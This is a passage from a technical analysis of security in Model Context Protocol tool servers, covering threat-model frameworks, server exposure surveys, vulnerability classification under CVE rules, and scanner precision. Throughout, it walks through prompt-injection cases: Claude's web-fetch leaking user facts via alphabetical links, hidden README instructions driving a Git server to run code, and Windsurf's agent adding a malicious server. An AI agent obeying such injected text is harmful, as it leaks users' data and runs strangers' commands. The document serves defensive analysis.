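The lethal trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison acknowledges. An agent that reads a hostile web page and then deletes the user's files does serious harm without sending any data out. Willison welcomed Meta's rule because its property C also covers changing state. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* keeps the name "lethal trifecta" but widens the private-data condition to include modifying external systems.

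Meta's rule permits an agent to combine untrustworthy inputs with the power to change things, provided it can't reach sensitive systems or private data. Toxic-flow analysis flags this combination if the changes are destructive. Whether the two methods give different results for a particular agent depends on what the developer counts as sensitive. A developer who thinks only of secrets might leave out a folder of public documents that would be damaging to lose.

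A tool's label can also be wrong in a way that is hard to foresee. Claude's web-fetch tool could leak data, even though it looked like a tool for reading. It could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had built a site of alphabetical links and persuaded Claude to spell out facts about the user by following one letter after another. The pages that Claude requested revealed the user's name, home city and employer to the site. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages. The leak built up over many calls to one tool, which SCAN-MCP's paths can't represent because they include each tool only once.

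Limits that apply per session have a similar gap. An agent might save an attacker's text from a web page to a file and read the file in its next session. The new session starts with an empty context, but reading the file brings that text back, so a developer who follows the Rule of Two has to treat the file as untrustworthy too.

The table applies the definitions to three sets of tools.

| Agent's tools | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Toxic-flow analysis | SCAN-MCP |
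|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web fetcher, private-file reader and email sender, on separate servers | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged as a data leak | Out of scope |
| Web fetcher and file deleter, on separate servers | Not flagged | Depends on whether the files count as sensitive | Flagged as destructive | Out of scope |
| File writer and command tool with a blacklist, on one server, with no outside content | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |

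The last row differs because, in SCAN-MCP, Zha and colleagues assume an attacker who can call the server's tools, through prompts or directly, whereas the other three approaches are mainly concerned with an attacker who plants text for the agent to read. If only the machine's owner can call the server, the chain just lets them get around a blacklist on their own computer, but if strangers can call it, they can run any command that the server's account allows.

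## Exposure: who can reach a tool or influence its inputs

Exposure, meaning who can call a tool or influence its inputs, takes two forms. In direct exposure, someone sends a call to the server over a network, with no AI agent involved. In agent-mediated exposure, someone supplies text that an agent reads, and the agent makes the call. Reviewers have to check the two separately, because a login requirement can stop strangers from calling a tool directly but not from influencing the agent through emails it reads.

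### Calling a tool directly

A direct caller connects to the server, requests its list of tools and calls one of them with any inputs it chooses. The caller sees every result and can keep trying different inputs.

A server can require credentials at any of these steps. Some servers may list their tools for anyone but require a key to run them, so "exposed" can mean different things in different surveys. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a survey by the internet-scanning company Censys, collected tool lists but never called a tool. Censys points out that a tool named `shell_exec` might not run anything, or might require a token.

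The login standard for MCP is OAuth, which works through access tokens. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the server refuses any request without a valid token. The client then sends the user to an authorization service to sign in, receives a token and attaches it to every later request. OAuth is optional, so an operator can use a fixed key or no authentication instead. Local servers that communicate over stdio are supposed to skip OAuth and take any credentials they need from the settings on the user's machine.

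### Influencing the agent that calls it

Agent-mediated exposure depends on who can write the text that the agent reads. The user writes the prompt, and any customer can do so if the agent is a shop's public chatbot. A web page may contain text from its owner or from anyone who can post a comment. Anyone who knows the agent's email address can send it a message. A file can contain text from its author and anyone else who can edit it, and a tool's output can include text from whoever supplied the data. A reviewer therefore has to consider everything the agent reads in a session, including results from servers unrelated to the tool under review.

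An attacker who can only influence the agent's inputs has less control than one who calls the tool directly. The model has to follow the attacker's instruction, and the attacker sees the result only if the agent has some way to send it out. But the call comes from the user's own agent and carries the user's credentials, so it can reach tools that no outsider could call.

The host may not provide much protection. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) examined four hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) and found that they ran the model's tool calls without verifying them. If two servers offered tools with the same name, a host could send the call to the wrong server. By default, the hosts asked the user to confirm each call, but an auto-run mode could remove that step.

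### The same tool in three deployments

Suppose a company writes a tool that searches its customer records. The table shows who can reach the tool in three deployments of the same code.

| Deployment | Who can call it directly | Who can influence it through an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Local server over stdio | The host that started it | Anyone whose text the user's agent reads |
| Remote server without login | Anyone who finds the address | Anyone whose text a connected agent reads |
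| Remote server with login | Anyone with a valid credential | Anyone whose text a logged-in user's agent reads |

The situation in the second row has occurred. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server for managing customer relations that its owner meant for internal use but left without a login. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

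The first row applies only to stdio. People often also use "local" for a server that runs on the user's computer but communicates over HTTP. Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that such a server accept connections only from the same computer, because one that listens on every network interface may be open to other machines. Even a server that follows this advice may be reachable through the user's browser. In a DNS rebinding attack, a malicious website changes the address behind its domain name so that the visitor's browser sends requests to a server on the visitor's computer. MCP servers must therefore check the Origin header, which identifies the site that a browser request came from. Censys also found a server called mac-bridge, apparently on a personal laptop, that was reachable from the internet and advertised tools for running shell commands and reading the clipboard.

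When a tool requires a login, its direct exposure depends on how hard it is to get a credential. Sometimes anyone can get one. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI workflows, that IBM disclosed in October 2026. Langflow's automatic login was on by default and gave anyone who requested it a session with full administrator rights.

OAuth can also fail when developers implement it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Nearly all the servers (96.6%) had flaws in dynamic client registration, the feature that lets new client software register itself automatically. Many of the flaws could lead to leaked information or a stolen account. But the tested servers were probably less well protected than average, because the researchers had to leave out 316 others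 where company access controls blocked testing.

Even perfect authentication changes little in the last column of the table. The GitHub attack described earlier worked because the agent already had access to the private repositories. Willison credits the attack to Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner in *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

### The Corvus study

In July 2026, Padilla looked for MCP servers on the public internet and tested many of them with a program called Corvus. The search used eleven sources: public logs of website certificates, the developer sites GitHub and Hugging Face, the package registries npm and PyPI, the MCP directories Smithery, glama.ai and pulsemcp.com, and the scanning services Censys, FOFA and Shodan. A second program sent each candidate address the opening message of an MCP session and kept those that gave a valid reply. Four runs between July 15 and 24 confirmed 640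 different servers.

Corvus has 34 test modules. Thirteen examine what a server declares about itself, and the other 21 send it requests. Padilla tested 414 of the servers but didn't run the modules that try to overload a server. The other 226 servers had gone offline, rejected every probe or gave replies that the program couldn't use. After checking the stronger findings by hand, Padilla filed 68 reportable vulnerabilities as security advisories, of which 19 were public when the study came out. The study's other main results are:

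- 380 of the 414 tested servers (91.8%) did not use OAuth.
- The 640 servers had 687 tool instances that offered shell execution, the ability to run operating-system commands, without a login.
- 193 of the 464 servers confirmed on July 21 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later.

The 91.8% includes servers that lack OAuth but may still require a fixed key, although Padilla at one point calls it a rate of "unauthenticated servers". In the July 21 run, only 106 of the 464 servers (23%) let callers use tools without any credential. The selection of servers also inflates the figure. The search program set aside servers that returned authentication errors during the handshake, and Padilla tested only servers with no authentication requirement, so many servers with working OAuth could not be counted. Zhou and colleagues kept such servers in their sample of 7,973 and found that 40.55% of the sample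 had no authentication, 29.00% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

A missing login isn't always a problem. A server that looks up the weather or searches public documents has no secrets to protect, although its operator might want a login to limit costs. In a random sample of servers without authentication, Zhou and colleagues found mostly tests and demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, with the customer database as the exception.

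The shell tools would be much more alarming, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. Padilla identified them from their names, descriptions and input formats, and sent only harmless test commands. A listed tool may not work, or it may run in a container that holds no data or credentials. An attacker could still use such a container to mine cryptocurrency or attack other machines, but that would be much less serious than taking control of a company's production server.

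The number 687 is doubtful. Padilla doesn't explain how the tools were counted, and the last three runs found only 17, 41 and 35 servers with unauthenticated shell execution. Even if no server appeared twice, those 93 servers would have to average more than seven shell tools each, unless the small first run, which has no such count, included many more servers of this kind. Censys had also reported exactly 687 "system control" services in April. The match may be a coincidence, but Censys was counting services in a much larger population, and only about 90 of the 687 had tools with names such as `run_command`.

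The 41.6% figure shows that servers became unreachable, not that their owners shut them down. Padilla mentions restarts and laptops losing their connection as possible causes. The scan itself may also have been uneven. Between the second and third runs, the number of candidate addresses rose by 13%, but confirmed servers more than tripled, from 140 to 464. It seems unlikely that so many new servers appeared in three days. If technical factors in the scan caused much of that increase, they could also have made some servers appear unreachable.

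Servers with critical findings disappeared less often (9 of 41). Padilla suggests that they stay online because they support real work. Some may instead have been honeypots, decoys that security researchers leave running to attract attackers.

The evidence for the published vulnerabilities also varies in strength. One server had a document search tool that passed user input straight into a database query. When Padilla altered the input, the reply was much larger than usual, which is good evidence that the input had changed the query.

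The evidence is weaker for a server called epwforge, which had a tool that would fetch any web address. Padilla reported this as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact addresses that the attacker can't reach. Padilla used the tool to send a request to the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address from which a cloud machine can get its own credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline request, and Padilla concluded that the server could reach the service and, by implication, the credentials. But a metadata service normally answers almost immediately, and a firewall that silently dropped the request would typically also cause a long wait. Padilla didn't retrieve any content from the service, and the delay alone doesn't show that an attacker could have obtained credentials. The tool's lack of restrictions was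 still a real problem, which the maintainer fixed by limiting the tool to approved sites.

Request forgery still matters for MCP servers. Google, JPMorgan and France's digital agency DINUM are among the organizations that have fixed this type of flaw in their servers, according to work by the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026). But Corvus's broader totals, such as 29 servers with request forgery and 38 with command injection, are estimates, because Padilla has not yet measured how often the individual test modules are right.

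### How many servers are exposed

Other surveys have found from a couple of thousand to tens of thousands of exposed MCP servers. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* describes the survey with the smallest count, an early one by the security company Knostic.

| Survey | MCP servers or services found | Access without a login |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 1,862 | All 119 servers checked by hand listed their tools |
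| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | 3,233 exposed their tools |
| Censys, April 28, 2026 | 12,520 | 11,379 listed at least one tool |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 640 | 106 of 464 in the largest run allowed tool calls |

These numbers don't reliably show growth because each survey searched differently. Censys had been collecting data for only four days when it counted 12,520 services. By May 6 it had counted more than 21,000, and much of the increase presumably came from its scanner reaching more of the internet.

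There are also fewer independent operators than services. One address hosted 177 services, and 42.6% of all services had exactly the same set of tools as at least one other. Some services were probably fake. A server named `prod-corp-mcp-server` offered what looked like API keys on 18 hosts, and Censys thinks it was most likely a honeypot or a test.

Censys has since counted a wider range of AI software. It found that the number of internet addresses running any of 44 AI products rose from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*). The most common product was n8n, with 113,926 hosts. This workflow automation program can connect agents to other services and stores the credentials for those services.

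The count also includes control panels for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run themselves. Censys saw two exposed panels six days after the first release that had one, in January 2026, and 85,478 by April 7. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) gives a later, lower figure of more than 54,000. Anyone who gets into such a panel may be able to give the agent orders directly and use all its tools, without having to hide an instruction in a web page. But a panel visible from the internet may still require a password, and Sabin notes that the counts don't establish whether an attacker could exploit these systems.

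Attackers have started to look for exposed servers. In 2025, the security company GreyNoise put decoy MCP servers online and saw no attacks designed for MCP (mbgsec, *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots*, 2025). By July 2026, Santander Pelaez had found searches for MCP servers in two weeks of logs from one small, unremarkable web host (*Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, 2026). *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that decoys run by the security company Wiz have captured real attacks on MCP servers and on LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models. The recorded activity included running commands and stealing credentials. An operator who leaves a powerful tool open to the internet should therefore expect attempts to use it.

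### Local servers and outside content

These surveys look for servers that answer over the internet, so they miss local servers that use stdio. Padilla also excludes attacks in which a document misleads the agent. A local server can still be exposed, because the agent that calls it may read text from anywhere.

Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server* describes flaws in a server that users normally run on their own computers. Users can set the one repository it should work with, but the server never compared that setting with the path in a tool call, so a call could name any other repository on the machine. Another tool could turn any folder into a repository, including one with private keys, and the agent could then read the files with ordinary Git tools. A third flaw let a call overwrite files. If the agent could also write files, for instance through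 Anthropic's filesystem server, a sequence of calls could run an attacker's code.

An attacker could do all of this without connecting to the computer. According to Cyata, the attacker could simply place instructions in a project's README file, an issue description or a web page, and wait for the agent to read them. Anthropic first classed Cyata's report as informational, reopened it after Cyata showed more serious effects, and fixed the flaws in December 2025.

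Cyata describes the tool calls that produce each effect but doesn't measure how often a model would follow the instructions in such a README. The server's exposure doesn't depend on that rate. If the user asks the agent to summarize a stranger's project, the stranger can get text to a model that can call the Git tools. Disconnecting the Git server before the agent reads the project would prevent this, but requiring a login wouldn't, because the agent would log in.

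## Vulnerability: when a capability counts as a flaw

The Git server's flaws were easy to classify because the user could restrict it to a single repository and the server didn't enforce that limit. Most tools have no such written limit, so two reviewers can agree on what a tool can do and who can reach it but still disagree about whether it is flawed.

### The official definitions

The CVE Program assigns identifying numbers to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and has rules for doubtful cases. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability both as an instance of "one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be ...", causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and as a set of conditions that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

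A weakness is a kind of mistake. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a companion catalogue, describes it as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances. Its entry CWE-78 covers programs that build an operating-system command from outside text without neutralizing characters that have special meaning to the shell. A program can have this weakness without being vulnerable, for instance when only the machine's owner can supply the text, because the owner could type the same command anyway.

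Under the CVE rules, a condition with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. One example of an impact in the rules is an increase in an attacker's access. Whether access increases depends on what that person could already access, so a reviewer cannot determine this from the tool's code alone. Someone has to cross a security boundary, but that boundary can be implicit rather than written down.

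### A file tool that runs commands

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a file-writing tool in bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop inside a container. The tool takes the file's contents and a destination path. Its description mentions no other effect, which implies an unwritten limit that the tool only writes files. But the handler inserts the path, unchecked and unescaped, into a shell command that runs with administrator rights. A path with the right punctuation ends the intended command and starts another, so whoever controls the path can run any command as the container's administrator.

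A person who lets an agent write files has agreed to file changes, but would be surprised to learn that a file's name can run a program. Having the handler create the file without a shell would fix this, and the tool would still do everything it is meant to do.

How much an attacker gains from the file tool depends on what else the agent can do. Bytebot's other tools automate the same desktop, so an attacker who can steer the agent might be able to open a terminal and run commands. The file tool adds little if that terminal has the same rights as the tool, but a great deal if the operator has disabled everything except the file tools. The container is a further boundary, and the attack that Sun and colleagues describe doesn't cross it.

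### Whether a command tool is a flaw in itself

Now suppose that a tool is supposed to run commands. Sun and colleagues exclude tools of this kind from their study. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The vulnerabilities they study arise when an attacker's input reaches a sensitive operation by a route that the developer didn't intend.
2. The developer of a command tool does intend its input to reach the shell.
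3. Calling the tool is therefore "expected behavior rather than exploitation of an unintended data flow".

Zha and colleagues, who built SCAN-MCP, use an unrestricted command tool as their first case study and treat it as a high-impact flaw. They start from the attacker:

1. The attacker is a remote user with no special privileges, who can call the server's tools through prompts or an API.
2. This user has no other way to run commands on the server's machine.
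3. The tool passes whatever it receives to the shell without checking it.
4. The tool therefore gives the user control that the user didn't have before, up to broad control of the machine if the server runs with elevated privileges.

The argument for exclusion considers what the developer intended the tool to do but overlooks whom it was meant to serve. In Sun and colleagues' own threat model, the attacker may write text that the agent has to process. Someone who installs a command tool has agreed to let their agent run commands for them, not for everyone who can email it. Still, the exclusion makes sense in a study of handler code, because no change to the handler could remove the danger and keep the tool able to run any command.

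Zha and colleagues' first premise, that a remote stranger can call the tool, is doubtful. It depends on the deployment, and they analyzed copies of public repositories without probing live servers. If a developer runs the same server over stdio on a laptop, the only direct caller is the host that started it. Their complaint about unchecked input is also odd, since a tool for running any command has no illegitimate input to reject. Their sandbox test does not help, because it confirms a report if the predicted effect occurs, and a working command tool will always run the command.

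The table applies the boundary test to one command tool in five settings.

| Setting | Who gains access | Where the flaw is |
|---|---|---|
| Local server, used by an agent that reads nothing from outside | Nobody | No flaw |
| Remote server whose login admits only administrators with shell accounts on that machine | Nobody | No flaw |
| Remote server without a login | Anyone who finds it | The missing login |
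| Local server, used by an unattended agent that reads strangers' email | The sender, if the model complies | The agent's design or settings |
| Server that promises only to list files | Anyone whom the operator allowed only to list files | The handler |

A missing login may be a flaw in the product or a mistake by its operator. The CVE Program tells assessors to treat default settings as vulnerabilities if they enable direct exploitation or cause surprising behavior, though they may make an exception for defaults that are well documented and widely known. An authorized user's change to the defaults should not count as a vulnerability if its consequences are well documented or commonly understood. Langflow's automatic login, which was on by default and gave strangers administrator access, is therefore a flaw in Langflow. Disabling a working login despite a clear warning is the administrator's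 mistake, not a vulnerability in the product.

### The confused deputy

The email example is harder to classify because every component does what its developer intended. Norm Hardy described an older problem of this kind in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also tell it where to save their debugging output. One user gave it the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

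The compiler had authority from two parties, the user who ran it and the company that had installed it, and it could not specify which authority it was using for a particular write. Hardy's solution was for the user to pass the compiler the file together with permission to write to it, so that the compiler would never use the company's authority on a user's behalf.

Bytebot's file tool is a similar confused deputy, since the caller supplies only a path and the handler supplies the administrator rights. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guidance also applies the term to token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts an access token meant for a different service and forwards it unchanged to a third service. The third service may then trust the request as if it came from the MCP server, or assume that the server has checked the token. MCP explicitly forbids token passthrough.

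In prompt injection, the model is the deputy, and Hardy's solution is difficult to apply. A compiler can track which file name came from the user, but a model's tool call doesn't reliably record whether the instruction behind it came from the user or from a stranger's email.

Prompt injection can create a vulnerability in the system as a whole without changing any tool's code or capabilities. The user's policy, written or not, is that strangers may not run commands on the machine, but an email containing injected instructions can let a stranger run them through the agent's command tool.

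One way to decide which component is at fault is to find where a repair could restore the boundary. The CVE rules similarly treat vulnerabilities as separate if each can be fixed independently. Changing the command tool's handler would restore the boundary only if the tool stopped running arbitrary commands. Changing the model might make attacks succeed less often but wouldn't guarantee the boundary. The developer of the agent application can restore it by withholding the command tool while the agent reads outside mail, or by having a person approve each command. The flaw therefore usually lies with the application, or with whoever assembled it from parts that were acceptable separately.

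Developers can reply that by this standard nearly every useful agent is vulnerable. Two of the CVE rules narrow that claim. The first, on documented changes to settings, excludes cases where a user knowingly switches off approval prompts. It helps less with the many hosts and development kits that ship without those prompts.

The second rule is that getting past an inherently imperfect detection technique should not count as a vulnerability, so a new wording that gets past a prompt-injection filter is not a new vulnerability. The bypass does count if the technique is fundamentally ineffective. This exception arguably covers the blacklist in SCAN-MCP's write-and-run chain, because an attacker who can save a script can run every command on the list.

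### The browser-upload report

In the upload chain that Zha and colleagues found, an attacker's web page receives a private file from the user's machine. They reported it to the maker of a widely used browser-automation server, which they don't name. The vendor first considered the report outside the project's declared security scope. About two weeks later, an update to how the server handled upload paths fixed the problem.

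The first answer is easier to defend than it looks, because an upload tool has to read files from the disk and the person running the agent is entitled to read them. A project can also reasonably say that it controls a browser and that the host is responsible for keeping the agent away from hostile pages.

But a scope statement mainly shows researchers which reports the project will handle as security reports, and users may still be relying on a boundary that it leaves out. The CVE Program doesn't leave the final decision to suppliers either. Assessors should generally agree with a supplier that says its product has a vulnerability, but the rules don't require the same deference when the supplier says there is none. If a supplier declines to assign a CVE number to a publicly disclosed problem, a higher body in the program has to make its own determination.

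In this case the actor is the owner of a web page, who would normally receive only the files a user chose to upload. The chain can give the owner other files that the server's account can read, which is a real gain. The gain would be much smaller if the agent already had tools for reading any file and sending it anywhere, because the attacker could target those tools instead.

The repair also helps to locate the flaw, because changing how one tool handled paths was enough to break the chain. Opening a page and clicking a button are ordinary uses of a browser. The CVE rules treat interdependent conditions that cause a vulnerability as one vulnerability, so a reviewer should count this as one flaw even though the attack uses three tools.

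Zha and colleagues regard the patch as independent evidence that such flaws matter in practice. The patch shows that the vendor thought the behavior worth changing, but it is weaker evidence that the vendor changed its mind about the classification, because software makers often tighten a check as a precaution.

### OX Security and the command that starts a server

A larger dispute concerns how a host starts a local MCP server. The host's settings name a program and its arguments, and MCP's development kit runs that command, whatever it is. If the program is not an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this arrangement a critical, systemic vulnerability.

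OX Security argues that developers inherit this danger from the official kits without warning. Its researchers ran commands on six live platforms. Its report lists ten affected products rated high or critical in severity and marks only three of them as patched.

flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* says OX Security contacted Anthropic on January 7, 2026, and quotes Anthropic's reply that the behavior is an explicit part of how stdio works. OX Security says Anthropic declined to change the protocol and said that developers were responsible for cleaning the input. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, Anthropic also argued that this isn't a valid security vulnerability because the user has to approve the file change.

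The Model Context Protocol's security policy is consistent with that position. It says that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", that a client already has full control over the server process it started, and that the stdio transport is not a sandbox.

For the ordinary case, this is right. A developer writes a fixed command into a program, and the kit runs it. The developer could have run the same command directly and gains nothing. The cases that OX Security exploited are different because somebody else got to influence the command:

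- Letta, a hosted platform for building agents, let logged-in customers add remote servers through its interface. Its own servers also accepted settings for local ones. OX Security altered a request accordingly, and Letta's production machines ran the command.
- Langflow gave a session token to anyone who asked, and the token was enough to add a local server. OX Security found more than 915 Langflow installations on the public internet.
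- Flowise allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. OX Security used an option of one permitted command to run another that Flowise would have blocked.
- Windsurf, a code editor, let its agent edit the settings file. Hidden instructions got the agent to add a server, and its command ran immediately.

All four products had a vulnerability, because each let someone run a command that they had no permission to run on that machine. Anthropic's point about user approval doesn't apply to Letta or Langflow, where the attacker submits the settings and no user is there to object. Windsurf's agent changed the file without first showing the user the change. OX Security calls the Windsurf attack "zero-click", but this exaggerates, because the attack begins with the user copying a prompt from the attacker's website.

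It is harder to say whether the development kit was also vulnerable. Cantina's *MCP stdio code execution risk* places the trust boundary in the product that uses the kit, at the point where a model, a user's input or a writable settings file can influence the launch command. A CVE Program rule supports the same conclusion. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, each vulnerable implementation gets its own CVE number if that functionality can be used securely, and they share one number only if it can't. Developers can use the kit securely by writing a fixed command into the program, so the rule favors separate numbers for Letta, Windsurf and the rest.

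OX Security is still right that calling a behavior "by design" doesn't rule out a vulnerability, because the design itself can be the flaw. NIST (2022), the US standards agency that runs the national vulnerability database, notes that fixing a vulnerability can mean changing a specification or even withdrawing it. When several experienced teams make the same mistake with an interface, its maintainers have a good reason to make it harder to misuse. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a bdtechtalks article, reports the vendors' defense that the design needs its flexibility.

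OX Security says that a list of allowed commands in the official kits would instantly protect every product built on them, but its own attack on Flowise got past such a list. It also proposes a flag that developers must set before running arbitrary commands, which would warn them without stopping anything. Its best proposal is to let users pick only from launch commands that the developer has configured in advance. This should work if the arguments are fixed too, and an application can already do it without changing the protocol.

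The six live platforms are much better evidence of this problem than the report's headline figures of more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Those figures don't measure how many systems have the problem. flyingpenguin splits the downloads into 73 million for MCP's Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. The total probably counts some installations twice, because installing a project that depends on the kit can also download the kit. Most importantly, a download count doesn't show whether a stranger can choose the launch command.

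### Naming the actor, the boundary and the gain

Anthropic's defense fits a person who configures their own computer, while OX Security's attacks involve an outsider who tampers with somebody else's settings. A reviewer can avoid this kind of confusion by writing one sentence that names three things:

- **Actor:** a person with stated access at the start, such as "a logged-in customer" or "anyone who can email the user". "An attacker" is too vague.
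- **Boundary:** the limit that the actor crosses and where it comes from, which might be a specification, a setting, a tool's description or an approval that the user gave. If nobody wrote the limit down, the reviewer should explain why a user would reasonably rely on it.
- **Gain:** what the actor can now do, leaving out anything that the actor could already do by permitted means.

For Letta, the sentence would be "A logged-in customer who is allowed to connect only remote servers can run commands on Letta's production machines." For the development kit on its own, it would be "A developer who chooses a launch command can run that command", so the developer gains nothing.

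If people still disagree after writing the sentence, it is usually because a boundary was never written down. The quickest remedy is to ask the vendor or operator which parties are supposed to be able to do what. If an assessor has made a reasonable effort and still can't decide, the CVE rules favor assigning a number, so that people can refer to the problem while they argue about it.

A vulnerability report identifies an actor and the boundary that actor can cross, as in "Anyone who finds this server's address can run any command on the company's payroll machine." The statement "This tool can run any command" includes neither, so it belongs in the capability inventory.

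## Scanner findings: what an alert on a tool server establishes

A scanner is a program that looks for signs of a flaw in a server's code or in its tools' descriptions. A typical alert gives a location, a type of flaw and a severity, such as "possible command injection, line 40, high", but not who could exploit the flaw or which security boundary they would cross. Before reporting a vulnerability, a reviewer has to find out whether an attacker can get line 40 to run, whether hostile input would survive the checks on the way there, and whether the attacker would gain anything they didn't already have.

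### How scanners reach a finding

Most tool-server scanners use one or more of four methods: pattern rules, data-flow analysis, checks of tool descriptions, and review by a language model. Bytebot's file-writing tool, which puts an unchecked file path into a shell command, is a good test case because these methods would treat it differently.

A pattern rule matches code or text of a certain shape. A rule for command injection might match any line that builds a shell command from a variable, such as the one in bytebot's handler. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) used 31 pattern rules to scan the code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry. The rules skip comments and the example credentials in vendors' documentation, but they can't follow what a program does with a value. The rule that matches bytebot's handler would also match a handler that accepts only three fixed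 words, or a leftover function that none of the tools call.

Data-flow analysis, also called taint analysis, follows the input through the code. Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, supports both methods. According to Semgrep's *Taint analysis*, a rule lists sources, sinks and sanitizers, which are steps that check the data or make it safe. The scanner reports any path from a source to a sink that does not pass through a sanitizer.

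Sun and colleagues, who found the bytebot flaw this way, treat every tool's inputs as sources. Their sinks are functions that run commands, fetch web addresses or open files. They list 93 for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python. In bytebot, the file path goes from the tool's input to the shell command without passing through a sanitizer. The handler with three fixed words would not trigger an alert if the scanner recognized the handler's check.

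Some of the paths a scanner finds can never run. Semgrep's *Data flow overview* warns that its engine considers every path, feasible or not, and tells users to expect both false positives and false negatives. A scanner can also raise a false alarm when a developer's own check works but is missing from the list of sanitizers. Dismissing that alarm doesn't correct the rule, as *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) points out, so the same mistake can recur elsewhere in the code. If a dangerous function is missing from the list of sinks, the scanner overlooks a real flaw. Sun and colleagues' program missed ten of the 130 flawed servers in a test because those ten had types of flaw it doesn't model, such as SQL injection.

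Data-flow alerts can also be hard to connect to a tool, because they may identify only a file. Sun and colleagues added a step that finds the handler around each alert. With this step, their program could trigger a flaw in 120 of the 130 servers, compared with 85 without it.

A description check examines what the server shows the model, mainly each tool's name, description and schema. It doesn't need source code, so it can cover remote servers whose operators don't publish any. Cisco's *MCP Scanner* can apply pattern rules, a language-model judge and the company's own detection service to this material, and a separate mode reads the source code when it is available. A description check on bytebot would correctly report a tool that writes files, which is unremarkable. Some description checks look for malicious instructions instead of careless code, with mixed success. In *When MCP Servers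 Attack* (2025), Invariant Labs' mcp-scan caught 4 of 120 malicious test servers.

In the remaining method, a language model reads and assesses the code. The model needs no list of sinks and can recognize a check written in an unusual way, but its reasoning can be wrong even when its evidence is accurate. Zha and colleagues, who built SCAN-MCP, compared 2,792 of their model's code citations with the real code, and 94% matched, some after minor clean-up. An accurate citation shows that a source or sink exists, but not that data can flow from one to the other.

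Scanners often combine these methods. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanner that first applies pattern rules, which need little compute, then a neural network trained on MCP threats, and then a language model for the uncertain cases.

| Method | What an alert establishes | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule | Code or text of a suspicious shape exists | That a tool runs the code, and that outside input reaches it |
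| Data-flow analysis | A path in the code leads from a tool's input to a sensitive operation, with no recognized check | That the path can run, and that no unrecognized check blocks the input |
| Description check | The description contains suspicious wording or offers a powerful operation | What the code does |
| Language-model review | A model considers the tool flawed and has given reasons | That the reasons are correct |

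None of these methods establishes that an attacker gains anything new, because the code usually doesn't show who can reach the server or what they can already do there.

### Precision by type of alert

Precision is the share of a scanner's findings that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that it finds. Kraishan measured precision by reading 294 findings, 42 for each of seven types, and used the results to correct the scanner's totals. For example, the scanner flagged 152 servers for command injection, but only 7 of the 42 sampled command-injection findings were real, so the corrected number is 152 × 7/42, or about 25 servers.

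| Type of finding | Precision | Servers flagged | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency with no fixed version | 93% | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Caller's token forwarded to another service | 79% | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Network access without authentication | 71% | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Unchecked web request | 71% | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Careless handling of secrets | 38% | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Overly broad permissions | 24% | 0.88% | 0.21% |
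| Command injection | 17% | 1.06% | 0.18% |

The types at the top are easy to recognize from a line or two of code. Those at the bottom depend on what the program later does with a value, such as whether text ever reaches a shell. Kraishan, the only rater, counted undecidable cases as false, so the real precision may be a little higher.

The most precise alerts flag servers that accept any version of an outside package. Such a server might one day install a bad version, but an attacker can't do much with that fact alone. Much more has to hold for a command-injection alert to be true, and a pattern rule can check very little of it. Five in six command-injection alerts are false, and nearly all dependency alerts are true, so a team that works through its alerts in order of severity will reach the less reliable ones first. Kraishan suggests letting the precise types block a software release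 automatically and running data-flow analysis on the others before a person sees them.

Software security scanners have long had low precision. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) cites NIST evaluations in which only 8–30% of scanner warnings were relevant to security. The paper's own benchmark contains 676 real flaws and 120 traps, pieces of code that look flawed but are safe. In one trap, a login function looks vulnerable to SQL injection because it passes the user's text to a database library, but the library keeps the text separate from the command.

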